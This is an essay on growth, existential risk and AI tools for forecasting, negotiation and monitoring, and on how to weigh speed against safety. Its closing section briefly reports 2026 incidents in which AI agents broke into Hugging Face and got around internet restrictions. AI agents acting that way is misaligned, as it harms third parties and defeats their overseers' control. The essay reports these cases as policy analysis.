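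The result also requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample, in which the hazard rate is A multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. The second factor falls on a fixed timetable and might represent safety policies that improve at their own pace. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative hazard is finite and civilisation may survive. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative hazard is infinite, so the acceleration makes catastrophe certain. Raising s while w stays at 1 creates the same problem.

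### Why richer societies buy more safety

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, society can sacrifice consumption to reduce risk, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning a risky way of making something. It keeps a fraction x of what it could consume:

consumption = A × x

hazard rate = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant, α measures how much danger technology adds, and β measures how strongly sacrifice reduces it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a case where α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society gives up nothing, the hazard rate doubles. If society gives up 29 per cent of what it could consume, the hazard rate stays the same and people consume 41 per cent more than before. If it gives up half, people consume as much as before and the hazard rate halves.

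Richer societies have two reasons to give up more for safety. Extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, and a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future. A poor society that can barely feed itself may reasonably accept a risk that a rich one would pay to avoid. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how earlier models by the economist Charles Jones and by Aschenbrenner lead to the same "pivot to safety", in which society accepts slower growth for a better chance of survival.

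Whether civilisation can survive for good depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, as macroeconomic evidence suggests, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life. Safety spending then grows fast enough to give civilisation a chance of permanent survival. If γ is 1 or less, even the best policy leaves catastrophe certain in the long run.

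Risk can therefore rise and then fall. At first, society gives up nothing for safety, and the hazard rate grows with technology. Later, as sacrifices become worthwhile, the hazard rate starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. Faster growth shortens the dangerous middle period and brings the safer period sooner. People who expect that growth also have a more valuable future to protect, so they may become more careful before they get richer.

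In the simulation, which starts in 1949, today's hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year. The rate peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has roughly a 65 per cent chance of surviving from today onwards. Jumping ten years ahead along the same path raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

This is a small gain for ten years of progress. Cutting the hazard rate by 2.6 per cent at every future date would have the same effect. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post, argues that people worried about existential risk mostly try to increase the share of resources spent on safety, which need not slow growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would not object, since they say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies.

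The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the 2020 version of the model for a different reason. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he thought it wrongly made consumption the source of danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version makes the hazard rate depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers his objection.

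### When experiments are the danger

The case for speed is weaker if the danger comes from developing new technologies instead of having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and add the pace of technological change to the hazard rate:

hazard rate = δ̄ × A^α × (pace)^ζ × x^β

Suppose society's safety policy stays fixed. Doubling the pace multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of years needed to reach a given level of technology, so it multiplies the total hazard by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, each experiment carries the same risk however many others are under way, and speed doesn't change the total. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the pace raises the total by 41 per cent, and if ζ is 0.5, doubling lowers the total by 29 per cent.

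A value above 1 is plausible when people need time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, as with large nuclear reactors. A value below 1 would mean that running experiments together is safer than running them one after another, which is harder to imagine unless precautions also change.

Policy can supply that change. Once society is already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as:

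ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1)

With the simulation's values for β and γ, the limit rises from 1 to 5. When many dangerous experiments happen at once, society has more reason to take precautions, and some precautions cover all of them. One programme that tests wastewater for new diseases can detect leaks from ten laboratories as easily as from one. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula doesn't fit this kind of precaution well. They conclude only that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous, and that good policy can make speed safer.

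Stopping completely would remove transition risk, but any state risk would continue. The newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Suppose that at today's pace a society would accumulate a hazard of 0.10 from waiting and 0.05 from experiments, and that ζ is 2. Going 1.4 times as fast lowers the total from 0.150 to 0.141. Going twice as fast brings it back to 0.150, and going faster than that raises it above today's level.

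*On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026), a commentary from the business newsletter 2PM, reads the newer version as a general argument against slowing down and concludes that risk is "outrun". But according to a passage it quotes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the safest growth rate can be finite, in which case slowing down from a higher rate would reduce risk.

### What if society responds badly?

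The optimistic results with policy assume that somebody chooses x well for the whole world. Carl Shulman, a researcher on long-term risk, made this his main objection to the early version of the model. A reader quotes him in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* as saying that the model treats policy on existential risk as a single collective decision that weighs consumption against danger. Real policy comes from many governments and companies, each of which pays for its own precautions while everyone shares the benefit.

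Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy may weaken or reverse their conclusion, but they think only a severe and lasting failure would make slower growth safer. They cite later work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on these risks even by ordinary economic standards. The history of technology races suggests that severe and lasting failures are common. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that fear a disaster still cut their precautions to win, and making them all richer would not necessarily change that.

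Better collective decision-making therefore speeds technology up, but it can also change whether that speed is dangerous. In the simulated case, a society whose technology doubles becomes safer if it gives up more than 29 per cent of what it could consume, and less safe if it gives up less. A reform that helps governments agree on such a sacrifice could make growth reduce risk instead of increasing it, but one that only helps companies choose better projects would bring the doubling forward and leave the sacrifice too small.

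Whether faster growth is safe thus depends partly on the quality of the decisions that might cause it. Tools that speed up research are less risky in a society that already responds well to danger than in one that responds badly. The argument isn't circular, because a society can be good at research and bad at shared precautions, or the reverse.

### How much risk is worth taking

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much existential risk a society should accept in exchange for higher incomes. In his simplest model, using advanced AI raises consumption by g a year and carries a chance δ of ending human existence each year. Society should continue as long as:

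value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < g / δ

Jones puts the left side at about 6 for the United States today, since people there value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. He then supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year at a risk of 1 per cent a year, so the right side is 10. On these numbers, society should continue with AI until it is rich enough for the left side to reach 10.

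How long this takes depends on γ. If γ is 1, the value of life rises slowly, and society should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times as high and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If γ is 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, with a total risk of 2 per cent.

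A society that greatly values consumption can therefore decide well by its own standards and still accept an enormous risk. People in the same society may also disagree about the gamble. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from higher consumption, so they may reasonably accept risks that rich people would refuse. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish actors should be willing to take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should, even if they value their own survival.

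If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the right side of Jones's rule is 5, and society should never start. With a γ of 1, that one percentage point changes the best policy from 40 years to none. A forecast that could distinguish 1 per cent from 2 would be extremely valuable, but nobody has shown that forecasters can do this for unprecedented events. Jones calls both rates "completely made up".

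He finds one important exception to the cautious results. If AI also leads to medicines that let people live much longer, large risks can be worth taking even when γ is 2 or more, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion for people alive today and compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his models, the best delay depends on the initial risk and the speed of safety research. According to a passage quoted in Import AI's *Timing superintelligence; AIs solve frontier math proofs; a new ML research benchmark* (2026), when the initial risk is low, waiting is worthwhile only if safety research moves exceptionally fast, and then only for a couple of months.

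Jones asks when the benefits of a technology justify its risk, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which growth rate makes catastrophe least likely. In Jones's simple model, going through the same sequence of experiments faster would not change the total risk, because the risk depends on where society stops. Better decisions would help mainly by getting society to stop in the right place.

### When progress brings the end forward

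In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord plots the value of each moment in humanity's lifespan as a curve over time, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), he considers how that area would change if every kind of progress, from science to moral norms, came a year earlier.

Whether faster progress is beneficial overall depends on what causes humanity's end. Suppose humanity has ten years left, and the quality of life rises from 1 in the first year to 10 in the last, for a total of 55. If the end comes on a fixed date, for instance because of an asteroid, advancing progress by a year means skipping the year worth 1 and adding a year worth 11 at the end. The total rises to 65. But if a discovery causes the end, advancing progress also brings the end forward by a year. Humanity then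 loses the year worth 1 without gaining the year worth 11, so the total falls to 54.

Ord argues that historical evidence of rising living standards can't settle whether faster progress is good, because it doesn't show whether progress also shortens humanity's future. He does not claim that progress is bad, or say which kind of ending is more likely. The sizes of the gain and loss matter as well as their probabilities. In this example, even a 50 per cent chance that progress brings the end forward would leave an expected gain, though a smaller rise in living standards would reduce it.

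Ord's example counts the years people lose when a catastrophe happens sooner, which fills a gap in the first of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's cases. They say that if catastrophe is certain anyway, faster growth can't make it more likely. That is true, but faster growth can bring it forward. They acknowledge a version of this when γ is below 1, since faster growth can then shorten civilisation's expected life.

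Ord also warns that economists can hide the problem by assuming an endless future or by giving less weight to later years. If the future is endless, every year that people skip is replaced by a better one from further along. Heavy discounting can make faster progress look good mainly because the losses fall on later people, whose welfare counts for less.

### Measuring s and w

None of these models measures how much a particular reform speeds up development or preparation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose a growth rate, Jones chooses a growth rate and a risk, and Ord moves all progress forward by the same amount. The models therefore don't give values of s or w for reforms such as a city adopting a prediction market or a government reorganising its scientific advice.

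If the chipmakers' roadmap alone shortened the time between chip generations from three years to two, s was 1.5 for one part of one industry. The experiment in Indian weaving plants measured productivity, so it is only indirect evidence about s. Neither result necessarily applies to virology or AI.

There is less evidence about w, partly because researchers have no agreed unit for preparation. They can count treaties, inspections or safety papers, but a hundred papers may reduce a danger less than one working vaccine. Gan observes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, even though his results depend most on that number. The success of the ozone treaties also does not show how much a given improvement in negotiation would speed up preparation for an engineered virus.

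Researchers could measure part of this by giving the same planning tool to randomly chosen laboratories and safety regulators, then comparing each group with counterparts that didn't receive it. The laboratories' results would give a fairly direct estimate of s, because people can see when a project is finished. The regulators might issue rules a third faster, but researchers would still have to judge whether those rules made a catastrophe less likely, without waiting for one to happen.

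## Can we choose improvements that help safety more than speed?

A reform can make the world safer even if it brings dangerous technologies forward, provided it speeds up preparation enough. Reformers could therefore look for improvements that help preparation and agreement a lot but speed up technical work only a little, rather than promoting better decision-making in general. Better inspections of weapons laboratories probably qualify, while a tool that ranks experiments by their chance of success probably doesn't. The idea predates the most detailed current proposals, which concern AI tools for forecasting, negotiating and monitoring.

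### From protective inventions to protective ideas

Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper, which Nielsen quotes at length. In biology, Bostrom wanted faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and slower work on biological weapons. He also counted information technology and "intelligence augmentation" as protective, and wanted people to pursue them as vigorously as possible because they could make people smarter, individually and collectively.

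Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later applied the same idea to knowledge, proposing "differential intellectual progress", or advancing ideas that reduce risk ahead of ideas that increase it. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, broadened this in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He favoured philosophy, social science and institutions for cooperation, and suspected that faster technology was harmful on balance, with many exceptions. He imagined people in the Middle Ages developing technology so quickly that they came close to building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but he doubted that these improvements could have replaced the wisdom people actually gained over the following centuries.

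Tomasik also raised the worry about better decision-making directly, seven years before Drescher asked how it might backfire. Carl Shulman had suggested forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and "science courts" as ways to help major institutions respond sensibly to AI. Tomasik answered that such reforms would "indirectly speed technological development", and wondered whether they might accelerate arms races if armies used them. He didn't estimate either effect, and the two question marks in the passage's heading suggest he was unsure.

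In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink, Anders Sandberg and their co-authors turned Bostrom's idea into a principle for governments and research funders. They thought three kinds of technology were worth speeding up: safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology itself less dangerous; defensive technologies, which protect people from it; and substitutes, which do the same job with less risk. Governments already favour substitutes when they subsidise wind and solar power over coal.

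In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for technologies that make defence easier, but adds the political condition that they should not give more power to a central authority, since the authority may be the source of danger. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. His main example is an imagined pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers detect the new virus within a day or so of its sequencing, filters in most buildings slow it down, and hospitals can make a vaccine from published instructions. The outbreak ends after two months, although only 60 per cent of people follow the basic advice. Prediction markets warn people early, but the filters and testers protect even those who ignore the warning.

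Buterin took especially seriously the criticism of his earlier writing that, if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there may be no time to build all these defences. People would then also have to slow the dangerous work down. He first suggests legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips might need weekly signatures from three international bodies, and would stop working if any one refused.

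Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. The figure is rhetorical, but if it is roughly right, a short pause could allow a great deal of preparation. The scheme would still require coordination, though. Somebody would have to persuade chipmakers and rival governments to accept the locks, then get three bodies to judge the danger well. Buterin also expects governments to exempt their militaries from most safety rules, and he considers militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe.

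### Who can tell what is protective?

All these proposals assume that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance. Nielsen thinks this is often harder than it sounds. A shield against nuclear missiles may make a country more willing to strike first, because it no longer fears retaliation. Bostrom has cited some forms of geoengineering as an example of technology to avoid, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change. Even vaccines can help an attacker who has them and denies them to everyone else. Nielsen found that well-informed people often called a technology "obviously" defensive or "obviously" offensive, but disagreed about which.

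Decision-making tools can also either reduce or increase risk. A good forecast of which viruses could spread between people is useful to both a vaccine maker and a terrorist. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

Sandbrink and his co-authors accept that prediction is difficult, but argue that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and sometimes influence its timing. They add that the principle may still help after a harmful technology has spread. The ozone treaties support this. Nobody needed to foresee the damage from CFCs when companies first sold them, because governments could still push for substitutes decades later. This argument is much weaker for a technology that could cause a catastrophe soon after it arrives.

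Nielsen similarly distinguishes existing technologies from new ones. It is often fairly clear whether existing technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, reduce risk. To assess the long-run effects of new ones, he recommends repeated reviews by independent people with different backgrounds, and wonders whether prediction markets could help. That would be a good use for them, though such questions can take decades to settle.

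But people can choose better than at random without a perfect classification. A funder comparing two projects only has to judge which one helps preparation more relative to the speed it adds. This may be possible for some AI tools, because their designers have described how each would work and who would use it.

### How the AI tools would work

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes the case for such tools. Some would help people understand their situation. An AI forecasting system could practise on thousands of past questions with known answers, then estimate the chances of new events and build up a public track record. If rival governments trusted that record, the system might narrow their disagreement about what is likely to happen. A fact-checking system could trace a claim to its evidence and report how well the evidence supports it. It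 could also grade other AI systems on truthfulness.

Forethought's later article, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, describes several other tools that would help people agree. The simplest is a facilitation tool for groups of 3 to 300 people. It questions each person privately, maps where they agree and disagree, proposes a decision and revises it after objections. By 2024, researchers had already built a similar tool, the Habermas Machine, and participants found it useful.

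In a negotiation, each side would have an AI delegate that learns what that side wants. The delegates would pass this to a neutral system, which would search for deals without showing either side the other's secrets. Suppose laboratory A would pay $5 million to have laboratory B delay a release, and the delay would cost B $3 million. B would pay $6 million to see A's safety tests, and showing them would cost A $4 million. If they trade the delay for the tests, A gains $1 million and B gains $3 million. Human negotiators might miss this trade because neither laboratory wants to reveal how much it values what the other can offer.

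Both sides may still be tempted to lie to the neutral system. If each exaggerates its costs in the hope of extra payment, with A claiming that showing its tests would cost $6 million and B claiming that the delay would cost $7 million, the trade will appear to leave both worse off and the system won't propose it. Forethought acknowledges that, according to known impossibility theorems, participants will sometimes gain by lying unless the system's designers give up many good deals. The designers can only try to make such cases rare or hard to recognise.

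Confidential monitoring is more ambitious. Two organisations would agree on a list of questions, such as whether one of them has stopped training a certain kind of model. An AI auditor would examine all the inspected organisation's relevant records, ask for anything that seemed to be missing, and report its answers to both sides. It would also report how good its access was and whether anyone seemed to have tampered with the evidence. Afterwards, the operators would delete the records from the auditor's servers.

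In a technology race, an inspection to confirm that a rival has stopped may also reveal how far it got. An AI auditor could avoid this by reporting only whether the rival has stopped and deleting everything else it learned. But both sides would have to trust the auditor, and a government with a secret programme would have a strong incentive to give it false records. Forethought thinks useful versions would need to be far more reliable than current systems. It suggests starting with legal and financial audits, and testing whether an auditor can tell real records from counterfeit ones.

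Forethought accepts that companies will eventually build many of these tools, but the timing matters. When AI is advancing quickly, even a few months could determine whether a protective tool arrives before or after the danger it addresses. In the 80,000 Hours article on AI and societal decisions, Qureshi compares this to mRNA vaccines. Scientists had proved the underlying technology by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines that used it didn't arrive until almost a year into the pandemic.

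People could shorten such delays by collecting training data, writing tests of how well a tool negotiates, or designing the tool so that officials can use it. In 2025, Forethought recommended that around 30 per cent of people working on existential risk focus on this kind of work. Qureshi is more cautious and suggests a few hundred people, partly because some projects could do harm.

### Could the tools bring dangerous AI sooner?

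One of those harms is that better tools might speed up AI itself. Qureshi describes two ways this could happen. Successful tools could attract money, excitement and knowledge to AI research as a whole. They could also directly improve a dangerous ability, since a system that forecasts well may be better at planning. Qureshi gives three replies to this objection, some stronger than others.

The most confident claim is that any added excitement would be tiny compared with the billions of dollars companies already spend on AI, while a small project could greatly affect decision-making because so few people work on it. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) make a similar argument about negotiation tools, which they consider peripheral to AI progress. Such tools might attract investment, but they might also draw talented people away from more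 dangerous work.

This answer applies well to the effect of building the tools, but much less well to the effect of using them. Suppose the world spends $100 billion a year on AI and a new forecasting project adds $100 million. Even if progress rose in proportion to spending, a technology that was ten years away would arrive only about four days sooner. But if AI companies then use the finished tool to choose experiments, and their research becomes 5 per cent faster, the technology arrives nearly six months sooner. The answer is most convincing for tools that hardly anyone adopts, but those tools won't improve safety much either.

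Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt partly recognise this. They say that some applications, such as automated research, could noticeably speed up AI if they succeed, and that people should then count the lost time as a drawback.

Qureshi's second reply is that builders can choose tools with less dangerous uses. Fact-checkers, for example, seem safer than systems for strategic planning or persuasion. This is sensible, but builders have less control over the result than it implies. A fact-checker that helps voters spot false rumours may also help an AI researcher spot unreliable papers, and data collected to train one tool can improve another. Still, some tools help safety much more than speed, and builders can favour those. A tool for confirming that a rival has kept its promise to stop, for instance, does very little to help anyone design a better model.

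The last reply is that some acceleration may be worth accepting if the tools greatly improve how people handle danger. This is true if the break-even condition from the previous section holds, but Qureshi gives no figures that would show whether it does. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make the comparison more exact by weighing the benefit of having the tool earlier against whatever else would have improved in the time lost to its development.

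Suppose a dangerous AI capability is due in 24 months and a monitoring tool that could contain it is due in 27. A project brings the tool forward by four months, to month 23, and the interest it attracts brings the capability forward by one month, also to month 23, so the three-month gap disappears. But if laboratories use early versions of the tool in their own research, the capability might arrive in month 20. The gap is then three months again, and everyone working on other precautions has four months less than before the project.

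Qureshi and Forethought both say that speeding up protective work is easier than slowing down dangerous work. Delays need agreement from officials or companies, while anyone can start building a tool, and few people will object. But because builders don't need anyone's agreement, any one team could release a coordination tool that helps cartels or coup plotters more than governments, an example of the unilateralist's curse. Qureshi's advice to get other people's opinions before starting offers modest protection against this.

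### Four tests for a tool

A funder could compare tools by asking whether each one helps research as much as it helps agreement, whether it works between rivals, who would get it first, and whether the market would build it anyway. The rough answers in the table are judgements based on how the tools are supposed to work, since nobody has measured these effects.

| Tool | Helps research as much as agreement? | Works between rivals? | Who gets it first? | Would the market build it anyway? |
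|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Often more | Only if both trust its record | Traders and large companies | Yes for finance, less so for rare dangers |
| Fact-checking | Perhaps equally | Partly | The public, if it is free | In part |
| Facilitation | Perhaps equally | Weakly | Companies and other organisations | Probably |
| Negotiation | Less, though it speeds up business | Yes, but lying may pay | Companies before diplomats | Yes for business deals |
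| Confidential monitoring | Much less | Yes, if it is reliable enough | Probably auditors and law firms | Probably not for treaties |

Forecasting does worst on the first test. A laboratory can use a forecast without anyone else's cooperation, while a treaty negotiator must persuade other governments to believe it. Facilitation has a similar problem, because a tool that helps 300 people agree on a safety policy can also help a company of that size choose its next product. Even negotiation tools speed up technology indirectly. Forethought expects better coordination to raise productivity across the economy, which would increase research budgets.

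In the race models, better decisions within each group can leave the danger unchanged or make it worse, so it matters whether a tool works between rivals. Monitoring works best between rivals, though it checks whether they keep their promises without enforcing them.

It is harder to judge from a tool's design who will have access to it. Qureshi expects the most powerful groups to get the best technology by default, and wants builders to spread it widely so that nobody gains a dangerous advantage. Forethought says that facilitation and negotiation for very large groups may need a lot of expensive computing, which would favour the rich. It also expects diplomats to adopt these tools later than businesses, so AI companies could be using them to make deals with suppliers, or with one another, years before governments use them to agree on safety rules. Wide access would reduce this imbalance,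 but it would also give the tools to groups with harmful aims. Qureshi guesses that such groups are uncommon, but that helps less if a few of them are very powerful.

The market test is the easiest to misread. When companies would soon build a tool anyway, extra funding does little good, because it only replaces work that somebody else was about to do. It also does little harm, since the tool and its effect on speed were coming anyway. A funder's choice therefore matters most for tools that the market neglects. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that early work may also lose its value because automation makes it easy to copy later, or because new methods make it useless, as deep learning did to older translation software.

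Encouragingly, the neglected tools overlap with the ones that do best on the first two tests. Investors will pay for forecasts of share prices, and companies will pay for help in choosing research projects, but hardly anyone can make money by predicting a once-in-a-century disaster or checking compliance with a treaty that doesn't exist yet. So the market will probably supply the improvements that add speed and leave governments and charities to pay for many of those that add restraint. Unfortunately, confidential monitoring, which looks best in theory, is also among the hardest to build. A funder who wants results within two years may have to choose something that helps agreement less.

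### Will reforms arrive in time?

Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, doubts that general institutional reform can help soon enough. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) describes the dilemma of a company close to building very powerful AI. Moving too fast may cause a catastrophe, but moving too slowly may let someone less careful get there first. A reader asked in the comments whether prediction markets, better voting systems and experimental cities could make civilisation better at handling such problems. The reader acknowledged the main drawback, that these ideas might take decades to influence national decisions, while advanced AI might arrive much sooner.

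Karnofsky replied that better institutions were a good goal, but he thought the timing problem was a big one. He also thought it was very hard to find a reform that would improve all decisions, because it is hard to predict how a change such as a new voting system will work as circumstances change. He preferred to first identify the specific measures that would most reduce the biggest risks, and then ask which institutional changes would help people evaluate and act on those measures. His own interest was in AI safety standards.

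AI tools partly avoid this problem because people can copy software in seconds, whereas a new voting system needs years of campaigning and several elections before anyone knows how it works. But rival governments would want to see an AI auditor work in less important cases before staking their security on it, and courts would have to decide whether to recognise an AI arbitrator's rulings. Forethought gives this as a reason to start early. The delay Karnofsky worried about may therefore come from building trust in the reform instead of inventing it.

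His other point is harder to answer, and it favours narrow tools over general ones. A tool meant to improve every decision will also improve the decisions of AI developers. A monitoring system built to check one agreement, such as a limit on the size of training runs, has a purpose that people can test, but the agreement may turn out to cover the wrong thing. Buterin makes this criticism of a proposed Californian law that applied to AI models costing more than $100 million to train. He notes that a Chinese company soon afterwards reported training a very capable model for about $6 million.

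### Restraint among AI developers in 2026

Events in 2026 offer some evidence about whether AI companies will slow down at all. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August and stopped one kind of training for two weeks. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after incidents of its own. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause because an agent had got around its internet restrictions. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October.

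On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The pauses show that companies in fierce competition can stop some of their work, at least briefly. But they stopped after their own systems had misbehaved, so they were reacting to accidents more than exercising foresight. It is also hard to say how much good judgement contributed, since the companies had reputations to protect and politicians were paying attention. None of the pauses bound a competitor, and a few weeks is too short to show what a company would do if a rival used the time to overtake it.

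In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Tomasik had warned in 2013 that if only the more thoughtful developers slow down, the less thoughtful ones are more likely to win, so he wanted all of them to become more careful together. The September accord asks all six companies for similar precautions, but a company tempted to break it still can't reliably check whether the others are complying.
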